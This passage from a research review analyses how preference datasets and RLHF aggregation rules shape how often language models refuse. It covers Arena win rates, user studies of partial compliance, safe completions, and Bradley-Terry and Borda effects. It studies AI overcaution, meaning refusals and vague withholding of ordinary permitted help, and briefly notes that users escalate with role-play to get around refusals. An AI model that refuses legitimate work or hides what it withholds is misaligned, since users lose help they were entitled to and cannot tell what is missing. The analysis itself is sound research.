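The last step is a regression that predicts the votes:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α + βz + γℓ)

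Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the votes. Including word count keeps a general preference for longer answers from being mistaken for a dislike of refusals.

Movva and colleagues report each result as a difference in win rate. This is how often a response wins when it has more of the feature minus how often it wins when the other response has more, with length held constant and ties excluded. Because they shuffled the order of the responses, a difference of −31 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response about 65.5%.

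### Refusals in four datasets

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Difference in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
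| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |

The last two rows come from the complete feature lists that Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) published with the first version of *What's In My Human Feedback?*.

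The crowdworkers who rated HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harm comparisons, appear to lean the opposite way from Arena's users on violent and illegal requests, but they also marked down responses that deflected. Both results make sense if they come mainly from different halves of the dataset, since the crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in one half and the more harmful response in the other.

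PRISM is harder to fit into a contrast between users and paid raters, because its participants were paid but favoured responses that engaged with them. But responses that asserted definite opinions won 8 points less often, and those with a neutral, formal tone won 9 points more often. Participants seem to have wanted the model to discuss abortion or religion in a balanced way.

The +44 figure doesn't show that PRISM participants dislike refusals more than Arena users do. Movva and colleagues compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each message, which exaggerates differences. The feature also covers brief acknowledgements, which aren't refusals.

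All these figures are associations, and the regression adjusts only for length. Responses that refuse may also be preachy, or come from models that people like less for other reasons. In predicting votes, the features achieve 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing in Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF, so they miss much of what influenced HH-RLHF's raters.

Even the description "refuses the request" is approximate. Movva and colleagues used a language model to look for explicit refusals and found them in only 8.8% of Arena pairs, while the refusal feature was active in 16%. At least 45% of the pairs behind the −31 figure therefore contain no explicit refusal, which probably makes the penalty for refusing look smaller than it is.

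Movva and colleagues call many of these votes misaligned because the strongest examples show users choosing harmful or sexual content over a refusal. But one of their printed examples is a crude cartoon script about a character's indigestion, which one model wrote and another declined as inappropriate. Reasonable people could disagree about that refusal, so some of the votes they call misaligned look more like ordinary judgments about borderline requests.

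### How often refusals win in Chatbot Arena

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) provides a more direct measurement, using 49,938 Arena comparisons with a single request and no follow-up. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. On a test set, the classifier matched the hand labels 88% of the time.

The labels separate ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality (such as declining to explain how to hack a computer), from technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information (such as being unable to look up today's gold price). Pasch also used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag sensitive requests among those that received ethical refusals.

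| Type of response | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical refusal of an unflagged request | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Ethical refusal of a flagged request | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Ethical refusal of a request flagged as illicit | 15% | 34% | 51% |

These figures include comparisons between two refusals. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against an ordinary response, and technical refusals won 13%. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the responses and their similarity to the request, an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21.

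Pasch suggests that users accept technical limits as unavoidable but feel judged by ethical refusals. The votes don't record users' reasons, so other explanations are possible. For example, when one response is that the model can't look up the gold price, the other response may contain an invented number, and a user who notices this has a good reason to prefer the technical refusal.

The smaller penalty for refusing flagged requests is also uncertain, because it may be more common for both models to refuse them. Suppose refusals win 5% and lose 60% of comparisons with answers, and win 15% and lose 15% of comparisons with other refusals. If the other model refuses 10% of unflagged requests and 40% of flagged ones, wins rise from 6% on unflagged requests to 9% on flagged ones, and losses fall from 55.5% to 42%. These changes are close to those in the table, even though users in this example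 are no more tolerant of refusals when a request is flagged.

With a 4% win rate, if two Arena users drawn from the same population voted on each of these pairs, they would choose opposite responses at most about 8% of the time (2 × 0.04 × 0.96), however much the win rate varied between pairs. This suggests that Arena users are fairly united against ethical refusals, though only the person who wrote each request voted, and other users might care less whether that person got an answer.

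### Users choose which requests to send

The users who send these requests aren't a random sample of Arena users either. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) use Arena data to model two decisions together: whether users send a risky or a safe request, and which model they think responds better, given that either might refuse. Their discrete choice model infers how much people value different options from the choices they make.

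Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models give better responses overall but refuse more often. Weaker open-source models can therefore compete for users who make risky requests. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the weaker models would lose this advantage and the market could become more concentrated.

Users choose what to request, which affects how to interpret the win rates. People who object to a kind of content are unlikely to ask for it, so they rarely vote on refusals to produce it. Suppose 20% of users would prefer a refusal when someone asks for an explicit story, but none of them makes that request. Refusals could then lose every vote in Arena even though a fifth of users prefer them. Paid raters have less control over what they see, so some of them judge responses to requests they would never have sent.

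### Whether refused users continue the chat

What users do after a refusal is another kind of evidence. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used published chat logs to estimate whether a refusal makes people less likely to send another message. The logs come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations from a public demonstration site, and WildChat, a free service that ran OpenAI's models.

People who receive refusals may differ from other users, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Kireyev instead relies on the randomness in how models produce text, which can lead the same model to refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo model contain the same request for an episode, based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied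 once.

The main estimates use every conversation with at least a slight sign of risk. For each request, statistical models predict the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues with and without a refusal. The method then corrects for errors in those predictions. Separate comparisons of closely matched requests serve as a check on the estimates.

This adjustment can make a large difference. Among people who sent risky requests to the open model Koala-13b, those who received a refusal were 21 points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to 3 points after the adjustment. Many of the people who were refused were apparently unlikely to continue whatever the model said.

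Kireyev estimated the effect precisely enough in 13 cases, each combining one model with one set of conversations. The sets include risky samples, which contain only requests with some sign of risk, and general samples, which come from WildChat's ordinary traffic.

| Model | Conversations | Change in continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
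| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
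| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven cases, refusals made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 points. The other six show no clear effect. For GPT-4.1-mini, the interval is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny effect. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it is so wide that refusals could have made users either less or more likely to continue.

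Kireyev attributes the difference between GPT-4o's two results partly to who used it and what they asked for, which is plausible, but the two intervals overlap, so chance could also explain the difference. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, and many users of both sites were enthusiasts or testers, so the results may not apply to people who use current chatbots.

Continuing a chat also doesn't necessarily mean that a user preferred the response. Users may leave because the first answer was complete, or stay to argue because they are frustrated. Kireyev used a language model to classify what people wrote after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated with tactics such as elaborate role-play to get around the refusal. Such tactics appeared in 6.5% of messages after an answer.

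Kireyev argues that the estimates understate how much refusals reduce satisfied use, because so much of the continued chat consists of users pressuring the model. The estimates could also overstate users' dislike of refusals, since someone testing the model's limits may leave after a refusal because the test is over. The logs support the finding that refusals often put users off, but they include no paid raters and no second response to compare with the first, so they can't show whether paid raters would feel differently.

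### Why the datasets differ

Arena seems to attract people with different tastes from those of paid raters, which is the most obvious explanation for the contrast. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped responses win in Arena and hurt them in HH-RLHF, and that Arena's users liked an informal tone while PRISM's participants disliked it. But PRISM's participants shared the Arena users' preference for engagement, so being paid or disliking informality doesn't necessarily make someone favour refusals.

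Differences between requests probably matter too. Crowdworkers wrote the requests in HH-RLHF's harm half to provoke bad behaviour. In Arena, OpenAI's moderation tool left unflagged 70% of the requests that received ethical refusals. These included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, which even a cautious rater might want a model to answer. But refusals of Arena requests flagged as illicit also lost more than twice as often as they won. If the requests alone explain the contrast, those in HH-RLHF must be considerably worse than Arena's illicit ones.

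People may also be more forgiving of a refusal when someone else made the request. The designer of the coup game knows that the game is real and loses time if the model declines, while a stranger has to guess at the purpose and loses nothing. However, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured refusals even though they had written the requests themselves, so authorship alone can't explain their preference. They might have favoured refusals because they didn't need the answers.

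The best-supported explanation for the difference between users and paid raters is the question they were asked. A crowdworker who would vote against the coup game refusal in Arena could still make it the winner in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF's raters also judged harmlessness separately from helpfulness, which may explain its preference for refusals. The penalty for deflection in HH-RLHF also suggests that one company's crowdworkers could favour or oppose engagement depending on what they had to judge.

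Still, the question and the requests changed together in HH-RLHF, so the dataset can't show how much of the difference comes from the wording of the task.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test this by showing Arena users and paid raters the same refusal pairs and randomly assigning each person one of two instructions. Half of each group would choose the response they prefer, as Arena users normally do, and the other half would choose the less harmful response, following a paid project's guidelines.

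| Group | Refusal's vote share when choosing the preferred response | Refusal's vote share when choosing the less harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 10% | 70% |
| Paid raters | 20% | 80% |

Existing comparisons resemble comparing the Arena users' 10% with the paid raters' 80%, which suggests a 70-point gap between the groups. In the full table, 60 of those points come from the instruction and only 10 from the people. If the percentages differed greatly between groups and hardly at all between instructions, the two groups really would lean in opposite directions.

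Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% would take about 200 independent votes from each group under each instruction. The study would need more in practice, because votes from the same person or on the same pair tend to be similar. It should include obviously dangerous requests as well as mild ones, since the groups might disagree only on the mild ones.

The researchers would also have to separate users' reactions to their own requests from their reactions to other people's. Each pair could go to the person who wrote the request, several other users and several paid raters. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, a 2025 paper, provides a precedent outside the study of refusals. Participants rated dialogues they had just held, and three outside annotators then rated the same dialogues as if they were the users. Its researchers averaged the annotators' scores,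 but a study of refusals would need to keep every vote to show whether outsiders agree with one another as well as whether they are more cautious on average.

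## Whether a partial answer settles the disagreement

A rater's choice between a refusal and a full answer doesn't reveal the reason for it. Someone who prefers the refusal may object to any help with the coup game, or only to the most detailed parts. Someone who rejects it may want every detail, or may just dislike a curt reply. A fifth of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues labelled were between two refusals, so how a model refuses clearly matters to some raters. If most disagreement is about bluntness and detail, raters on both sides should accept an answer that discusses how unrest spreads but leaves out how plotters recruit army officers. But if raters disagree about helping at all, a partial answer will leave many of them unhappy.

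### How a compromise can win and still divide raters

Suppose 100 raters see three responses to the coup game and rank them as follows.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Refusal |
| 40 | Refusal | Partial compliance | Full compliance |
| 10 | Partial compliance | Full compliance | Refusal |
| 10 | Partial compliance | Refusal | Full compliance |

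Full compliance and refusal tie at 50 votes each. The partial answer beats either one by 60 to 40, so a majority label would record it as the winner in both comparisons. Yet 80 of the 100 raters would have preferred a different response. Two raters drawn at random would disagree about 48% of the time in either comparison, compared with 50% when choosing between full compliance and refusal.

If raters objected only to the bluntness of a refusal and the excessive detail of a full answer, most would rank the partial answer first, and it would easily beat each of the others in a direct comparison. To find out whether this is the case, researchers need each rater's ranking of all three responses, or at least the number of raters who find the partial answer acceptable.

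### Reactions to five types of response

The most direct evidence comes from the user study by Zheng and colleagues, although it collected ratings of single responses rather than rankings. The 480 participants, all in the United States, each used four chatbots, which dealt separately with dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They sent each chatbot two requests, imagining a benign motive for one and a malicious motive for the other.

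GPT-4o wrote all the responses in advance. Each participant saw four full answers and one example each of direct refusal, explained refusal, redirection and partial compliance. Half the participants saw the full answers in response to benign requests and the other four types in response to malicious ones. For the other half, this was reversed. Participants rated each response on several seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 evaluations. The table shows the difference between the average rating for each type and the average for full compliance.

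| Type of response | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −2.36 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −3.08 | −1.45 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −1.71 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −0.62 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on every measure. Participants still liked full compliance best, even when they had a malicious motive.

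The type of response explained 21.9% of the variance in judgments of ethical appropriateness (measured by eta squared), while the motive explained 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's behavior strongly shapes people's views of how it should behave.

But the figure for motive is an average over all responses, so opposite effects can cancel out. A malicious motive might make a refusal seem more appropriate and a full answer less so. Zheng and colleagues measure that effect separately, as the match between motive and response, and it explains 1.3% of the variance. Adding up the coefficients in another of their regressions gives the average appropriateness rating for each combination of motive and response, relative to a full answer to someone with a benign motive.

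| Type of response | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0 | −0.31 |
| Partial compliance | −0.66 | −0.87 |
| Explained refusal | −1.92 | −1.28 |
| Redirection | −2.02 | −1.72 |
| Direct refusal | −3.05 | −1.97 |

Participants rated a direct refusal about a point more appropriate when their motive was malicious, but motive made little difference to their view of partial answers. Zheng and colleagues instead conclude from the same regression that people with malicious motives react more negatively to refusals. But the regression includes a term for whether motive and response match, which is already determined by the motive and response together. The individual coefficients therefore have no unique meaning, and only their sums can be interpreted. The sums for satisfaction also show that participants with malicious motives were less unhappy with all three kinds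 of refusal.

All the requests were harmless on their face, and the team screened the responses for harmful content, so the preference for full compliance doesn't mean that people want models to give criminals dangerous details. In one case, the user asks how vaccines work in order to write a speech claiming that they don't. An accurate explanation would be of little use for such a speech, so a participant could reasonably consider it appropriate whatever the user's motive.

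### Why the averages don't show agreement

A partial answer can average a rating of 5 because everyone gives it 5, or because half give it 7 and half give it 3. Only in the first case would partial answers settle the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues don't report the spread of ratings for each type of response. Their coefficients and effect sizes imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 points for appropriateness within response types, but that figure pools all five types and includes differences between requests as well as between people. If the public repository linked in the paper contains the individual ratings, anyone could check whether people agree more about partial answers than about refusals.

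Even so, the rough figure shows why partial answers, though a popular compromise, can lead to more disagreement. If ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.7, and a rater's scores for two responses are independent, the average differences in the first table of results imply that 84% of raters would consider full compliance more appropriate than a direct refusal, but only 60% would consider it more appropriate than partial compliance. Two raters would therefore disagree 27% of the time in the first comparison and 48% in the second. The exact percentages depend on these assumptions, but raters generally divide more evenly when they like two responses about equally. A developer who replaced refusals with partial answers could see more disagreement even though fewer people were seriously dissatisfied.

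Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not represent people in other countries, that each exchange lasted only one turn, and that they couldn't confirm participants stayed in their assigned roles. Someone playing a role also loses nothing when the chatbot refuses, and may form a preference on the spot.

### Disagreement about what counts as partial

Raters can agree that a partial answer is the best choice only if they agree on which responses are partial answers. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025), two annotators sorted 500 responses to requests for demeaning content about demographic groups. They agreed on 95.8% of them, mostly because the great majority were plain refusals. For partial refusals, agreement was only 48.57%. The published figures imply that at least one annotator gave this label to 35 responses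 and both gave it to 17, so the label was involved in 18 of their 21 disagreements.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with a simpler question. Three of the researchers marked whether each of 450 responses was a refusal, and they disagreed on roughly 11%. Joad and colleagues describe the disputed cases as ambiguous partial compliance. In one, a user asks how to annihilate bed bugs, and the model says it can't give specific pest control advice but offers general information. The label is broad, though, and in another of their examples the model just asks the user for more details before recommending a restaurant.

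Clear definitions and practice can help raters agree. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two researchers sorted 100 responses into full, partial and non-compliance and agreed on every one. They had refined their definitions over three rounds of practice and judged only what a response delivered, regardless of what it claimed to be doing. But the sample probably contained few partial answers, since only 4% of the study's 3,200 responses from 16 recent models were partial.

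Researchers also use the same words for different things. Zheng and colleagues' partial answers never mention a limit, while Khorramrouz and Levy count a response as a partial refusal if it complies but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has a separate category for responses that supply the content but disavow it. The table shows how each scheme would probably label three responses to the coup game.

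| Response | Zheng and colleagues | Khorramrouz and Levy | *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | *From Behavior to Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague remarks about strategy games | Partial compliance | No clear match | Non-compliance | Partial compliance |
| A complete design, with a note that the model doesn't endorse coups | Full compliance | Partial refusal | Full compliance | Compliance with disavowal |
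| Most of a design, with a note that it leaves out how to recruit officers | No clear match | Partial refusal | Partial compliance | Partial compliance |

People who disagree about how to classify a response may still prefer the same one. Two raters could both choose the design with the disclaimer, one because it is complete and the other because it includes a warning. But disagreement over classification makes it harder to combine results across studies, and would make a guideline such as "prefer partial compliance on borderline requests" hard to follow.

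### What an explanation adds

Explaining a refusal also softens it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, explained refusals scored 0.91 points higher than direct ones for appropriateness and 0.60 higher for helpfulness. Explanations seem to make refusals easier to defend but not much more useful.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested explanations for refusals due to lack of knowledge in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each of 599 participants rated 18 responses to factual questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, and the rest were a mix of correct and false answers. Some participants saw only a statement that the system couldn't answer. Others also saw a reason, either that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

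When participants saw two refusals, explanations raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When they saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Explanations may help less when they are repeated. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones.

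Participants were close to unanimous about the unexplained refusals, since an average of 1.23 is possible only if at least 77% of the ratings were 1, the lowest score. The average of 1.91 could mean that most participants moved up to 2, or that about 30% gave a 4 while the rest stayed at 1. In the second case, the explanation would have created a disagreement where there had been almost none.

Participants differed in their general attitudes toward refusals. After the task, they responded to statements about refusals, including that they are frustrating. Their negative views averaged 3.12, near the middle of what appears to be another five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.12. Participants with a stronger need for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused. A lasting trait can therefore affect how someone feels about a model that refuses, even if nearly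 everyone dislikes a particular unexplained refusal.

The benefit of explanations may not extend to borderline requests, since Chatbot Arena's users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones. Most of the refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* gave ethical reasons, and Li, Wang and colleagues say that giving such reasons shifts the blame onto the user. A game designer with an innocent request might prefer no explanation to one that sounds like an accusation.

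### The honesty objection

Partial compliance did well in the study by Zheng and colleagues, but the responses were "deliberately vague" and did not disclose that detail was withheld. A camper who asks how to make fire without matches could conclude that the model has only general information, or that nothing more specific exists, and might not look elsewhere.

The participants didn't seem to notice when a partial answer withheld information. They rated partial compliance slightly higher for transparency than refusals that gave a reason, though the gap of 0.16 points is too small to mean much. They were rating how openly the chatbot had decided what to disclose, and people can't judge that well if they don't know that it withheld something. High ratings for a vague answer are therefore weak evidence that people would approve of the vagueness if they knew about it.

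Raters who see a full answer beside a vague one can more easily notice the missing details, and they may then mark the vague answer down as poor work or as evasive. Partial compliance was popular among people who saw one response at a time, but it might not remain popular when raters compare it directly with a full answer.

Defenders of vague answers can point to research, cited by Zheng and colleagues, showing that people are often vague out of politeness when a plain refusal would strain a relationship. Stating precisely what a model has left out could also tell a malicious user what to search for. But politeness between friends depends on the listener being able to recognize a vague answer as a refusal, and a chatbot user may have no reason to suspect one.

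### Safe completions

A response can also give limited help and say what it leaves out. OpenAI moved toward such responses with GPT-5 in August 2025, using a training method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier training taught models either to answer in full or to refuse, depending on how harmful the user's intent seemed. One of those models, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks compound but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

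Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the user's intent. A model can answer directly, give high-level guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative. Two reward models score the result between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, and training uses the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose the policy forbids detailed advice on recruiting army officers. A full answer to the coup game might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.18. A partial answer with scores of 0.6 and 1 would get 0.6, the highest reward, and a bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 would get 0.1. If the policy allowed the advice, the full answer would score 1 for safety and get the highest reward, 0.9. Under this method, partial answers therefore get the highest reward only where the policy forbids full ones, and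 people who disagree about the coup game could disagree just as much about what the policy should forbid.

In the fireworks example, GPT-5 says it can't give detailed instructions and names some of what it is withholding, such as the electrical currents. It then points to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offers a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a public summary of the work, describes the response as explaining why the model can't fully comply. This meets the honesty objection, but the training doesn't guarantee the same openness every time. The helpfulness score rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", but the description of the middle option asks only for high-level guidance within the safety limits. In the team's evaluation, a response that partly addressed the request could score 3 out of 4 for helpfulness whether or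 not it admitted leaving something out.

It is unclear whether a response becomes much less appealing when it is open about what it leaves out. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the response type closest to GPT-5's reply was redirection, which participants rated 1.37 points less helpful than partial compliance. But redirection offered related material instead of a general answer to the request, so the two types differed in content as well as honesty. None of the five types both gave general help and stated what was missing.

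Yuan and colleagues had three to five reviewers compare each pair of responses from models trained in the two ways, using 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. When the models differed only in their safety training, reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of judgments and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They found GPT-5 more helpful than o3 in 56% of judgments and o3 more helpful in 32%. Reviewers also rated the newer models' responses as safe slightly more often, and preferred them for balancing help and harm.

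These results show that reviewers preferred safe completions on average, but not that they agreed with one another. With 53% of votes on one side and 30% on the other, two reviewers of the same pair could have chosen opposite responses from 0% to about 38% of the time. Yuan and colleagues don't report the figure, although they had several votes for each pair. They also asked reviewers which values motivated their rankings, so the unpublished comments might show whether the dissenters objected to the amount of help or to the way the model gave it. Many pairs probably contained two full answers or two refusals, which the researchers would need to separate out first.

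Later work has made refusals more supportive without testing whether that reduces disagreement. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) used a detailed prompt to make a model refuse warmly, suggest a coping step and refer users to professional help. The model's score for refusal quality rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. A language model gave the scores, based partly on whether the response referred users to outside help, as the prompt had instructed. Two people checked a sample of the scores, but the researchers didn't ask users which responses they preferred.

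Disclosing what a partial answer leaves out could revive the original dispute. A vague answer to the coup game may satisfy both a permissive rater who thinks the model has done its best and a cautious rater who sees nothing dangerous in it. But a permissive rater who is told that the answer leaves out how plotters recruit officers has a specific omission to object to. If the two raters then vote differently, the vague answer had only hidden their disagreement.

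## What a model learns from pooled votes about refusing

The rule for turning raters' votes into labels can greatly change how often a model refuses, because training exaggerates small differences in how often each response wins. Under one rule, the model can almost never give a refusal that 40% of raters prefer, while under another it can usually give a refusal that only 20% prefer.

### From votes to scores

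Suppose 40% of raters prefer the refusal in the coup game and 60% prefer the helpful response. The developer has many pairs that divide people in the same way, and draws raters at random for each one. With one rater per pair, the refusal wins 40% of the labels. With three raters and a majority label, it wins only if at least two of them prefer it:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

With five raters, the refusal gets 31.7% of the labels. Adding raters makes the majority label a better guide to what most people prefer, but the labels then carry less information about what everyone else prefers.

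If the reward model fits these shares exactly, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(share / (1 − share)).

| Labels | Refusal's share of labels | Refusal's score minus helpful response's score |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 40.0% | −0.41 |
| Majority of three | 35.2% | −0.61 |
| Majority of five | 31.7% | −0.77 |

The gap nearly doubles from the first row to the last, although no rater has changed their mind. A developer who collects five votes but trains on each one separately would keep the gap at −0.41.

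### How training amplifies the gap

When training the language model to earn high scores, the developer usually penalises it for moving too far from its starting version. The penalty is a number, β, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's response probabilities have changed. The best balance between reward and penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a model that chooses between two responses, this gives:

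odds of refusing = starting odds × exp(score gap / β)

The table shows how often a model would refuse if it started at even odds.

| Labels | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Majority of five | 32% | 18% | 0.05% |

With β at 1, the model's refusal rate equals the share of labels that favor refusing. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the gap by ten, and the 40% minority favoring refusal almost disappears even if the developer uses single votes. Using majority labels instead reduces the remaining refusals by another factor of about 36.

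A β of 0.1 is a realistic setting. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) used it to train models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but it has the same ideal solution as training with one.

The amplification favours whichever side has the majority. If 60% of raters preferred the refusal, the model trained on single votes would refuse 98.3% of the time instead of 1.7%. This may be reasonable if the model needs one default, since a user who asks the same question twice probably doesn't want a refusal one time and a full answer the next. But a developer who looks only at the trained model can't tell that 40% of raters disagreed, so has no reason to try a partial answer or review the policy.

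These figures assume that the reward model fits the label shares perfectly, that the two responses are the only ones available, and that training continues until it reaches the ideal balance. In practice, training often stops earlier and combines several rewards, and the model chooses among many possible wordings. The results also depend on how often the model refuses before training. A model that initially refuses 90% of the time would still refuse about 13.5% of the time after training on single votes, and 0.4% after training on majority-of-five labels.

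Real reward models also have to score responses to requests they have never seen. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, once with majority labels and once with every vote as a separate example. On new pairs where raters largely agreed, the average predicted probability that the higher-scoring response would win was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all votes. Keeping every vote made the predictions less confident, as the calculation suggests.

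The score gap was still a poor guide to disagreement. When a seriously contested pair was compared with another pair, the contested pair had the smaller gap 46% of the time with majority labels and 44% with all votes, both slightly worse than guessing. The models may have learned that raters are unreliable in general without learning which requests divide them.

### Refusing if any rater objects

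Some developers might prefer to protect the minority. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever anyone thinks that complying is unsafe. If 20% of people object to an answer and four randomly chosen raters judge it, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Adding raters makes refusal more likely.

| Raters | Chance of refusal if 5% object | Chance of refusal if 20% object |
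|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 4 | 19% | 59% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |

Using this rule to label training data would make the number of raters matter even more. If 20% of people object, three raters produce a refusal label 49% of the time and four produce one 59% of the time. If the model starts out equally likely to refuse or answer, and β is 0.1, it would refuse 38% of the time with three raters and 97% with four. A developer who hired a fourth rater to make the labels more reliable would end up with a model that almost always refuses, although 80% of people want an answer.

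The rule makes sense for severe dangers, where one expert may notice something that everyone else missed. It works poorly for borderline requests, because someone almost always objects to them. It also counts a careless click the same as a considered objection, so a 5% error rate would be enough to produce the refusals in the middle column.

A threshold based on the share of objections avoids some of these problems. If 20% of people object and the model refuses only when at least 25 of 100 raters do, the chance of a refusal is about 13%, and it falls further as the panel grows. Like the any-objection rule, the threshold still overrides some people, but they are usually the 20% who object instead of the 80% who want help.

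### Pooling as a Borda count

With three or more possible responses, a reward model can give its highest score to one response even though most raters prefer another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's values, mood or interpretation of the instructions. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on votes affected by hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which here is a response's average vote share against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair of responses equally often.

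Training adjusts each response's score until its predicted average vote share matches its actual share. A higher score raises the predicted share against every alternative, so the response with the highest average share ends up with the highest score.

Suppose 100 raters rank three responses to the coup game.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Full compliance | Polite refusal | Refusal with a lecture |
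| 40 | Polite refusal | Refusal with a lecture | Full compliance |

Full compliance beats each refusal by 60 votes to 40. But the polite refusal wins every vote against the lecture, which raises its average.

| Response | Share against full compliance | Share against polite refusal | Share against lecture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Polite refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
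| Refusal with a lecture | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The polite refusal therefore gets the highest score. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that it beats full compliance 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer the refusal. If all three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model will refuse politely about 95% of the time. Without the lecture as a candidate, it would refuse 1.7% of the time.

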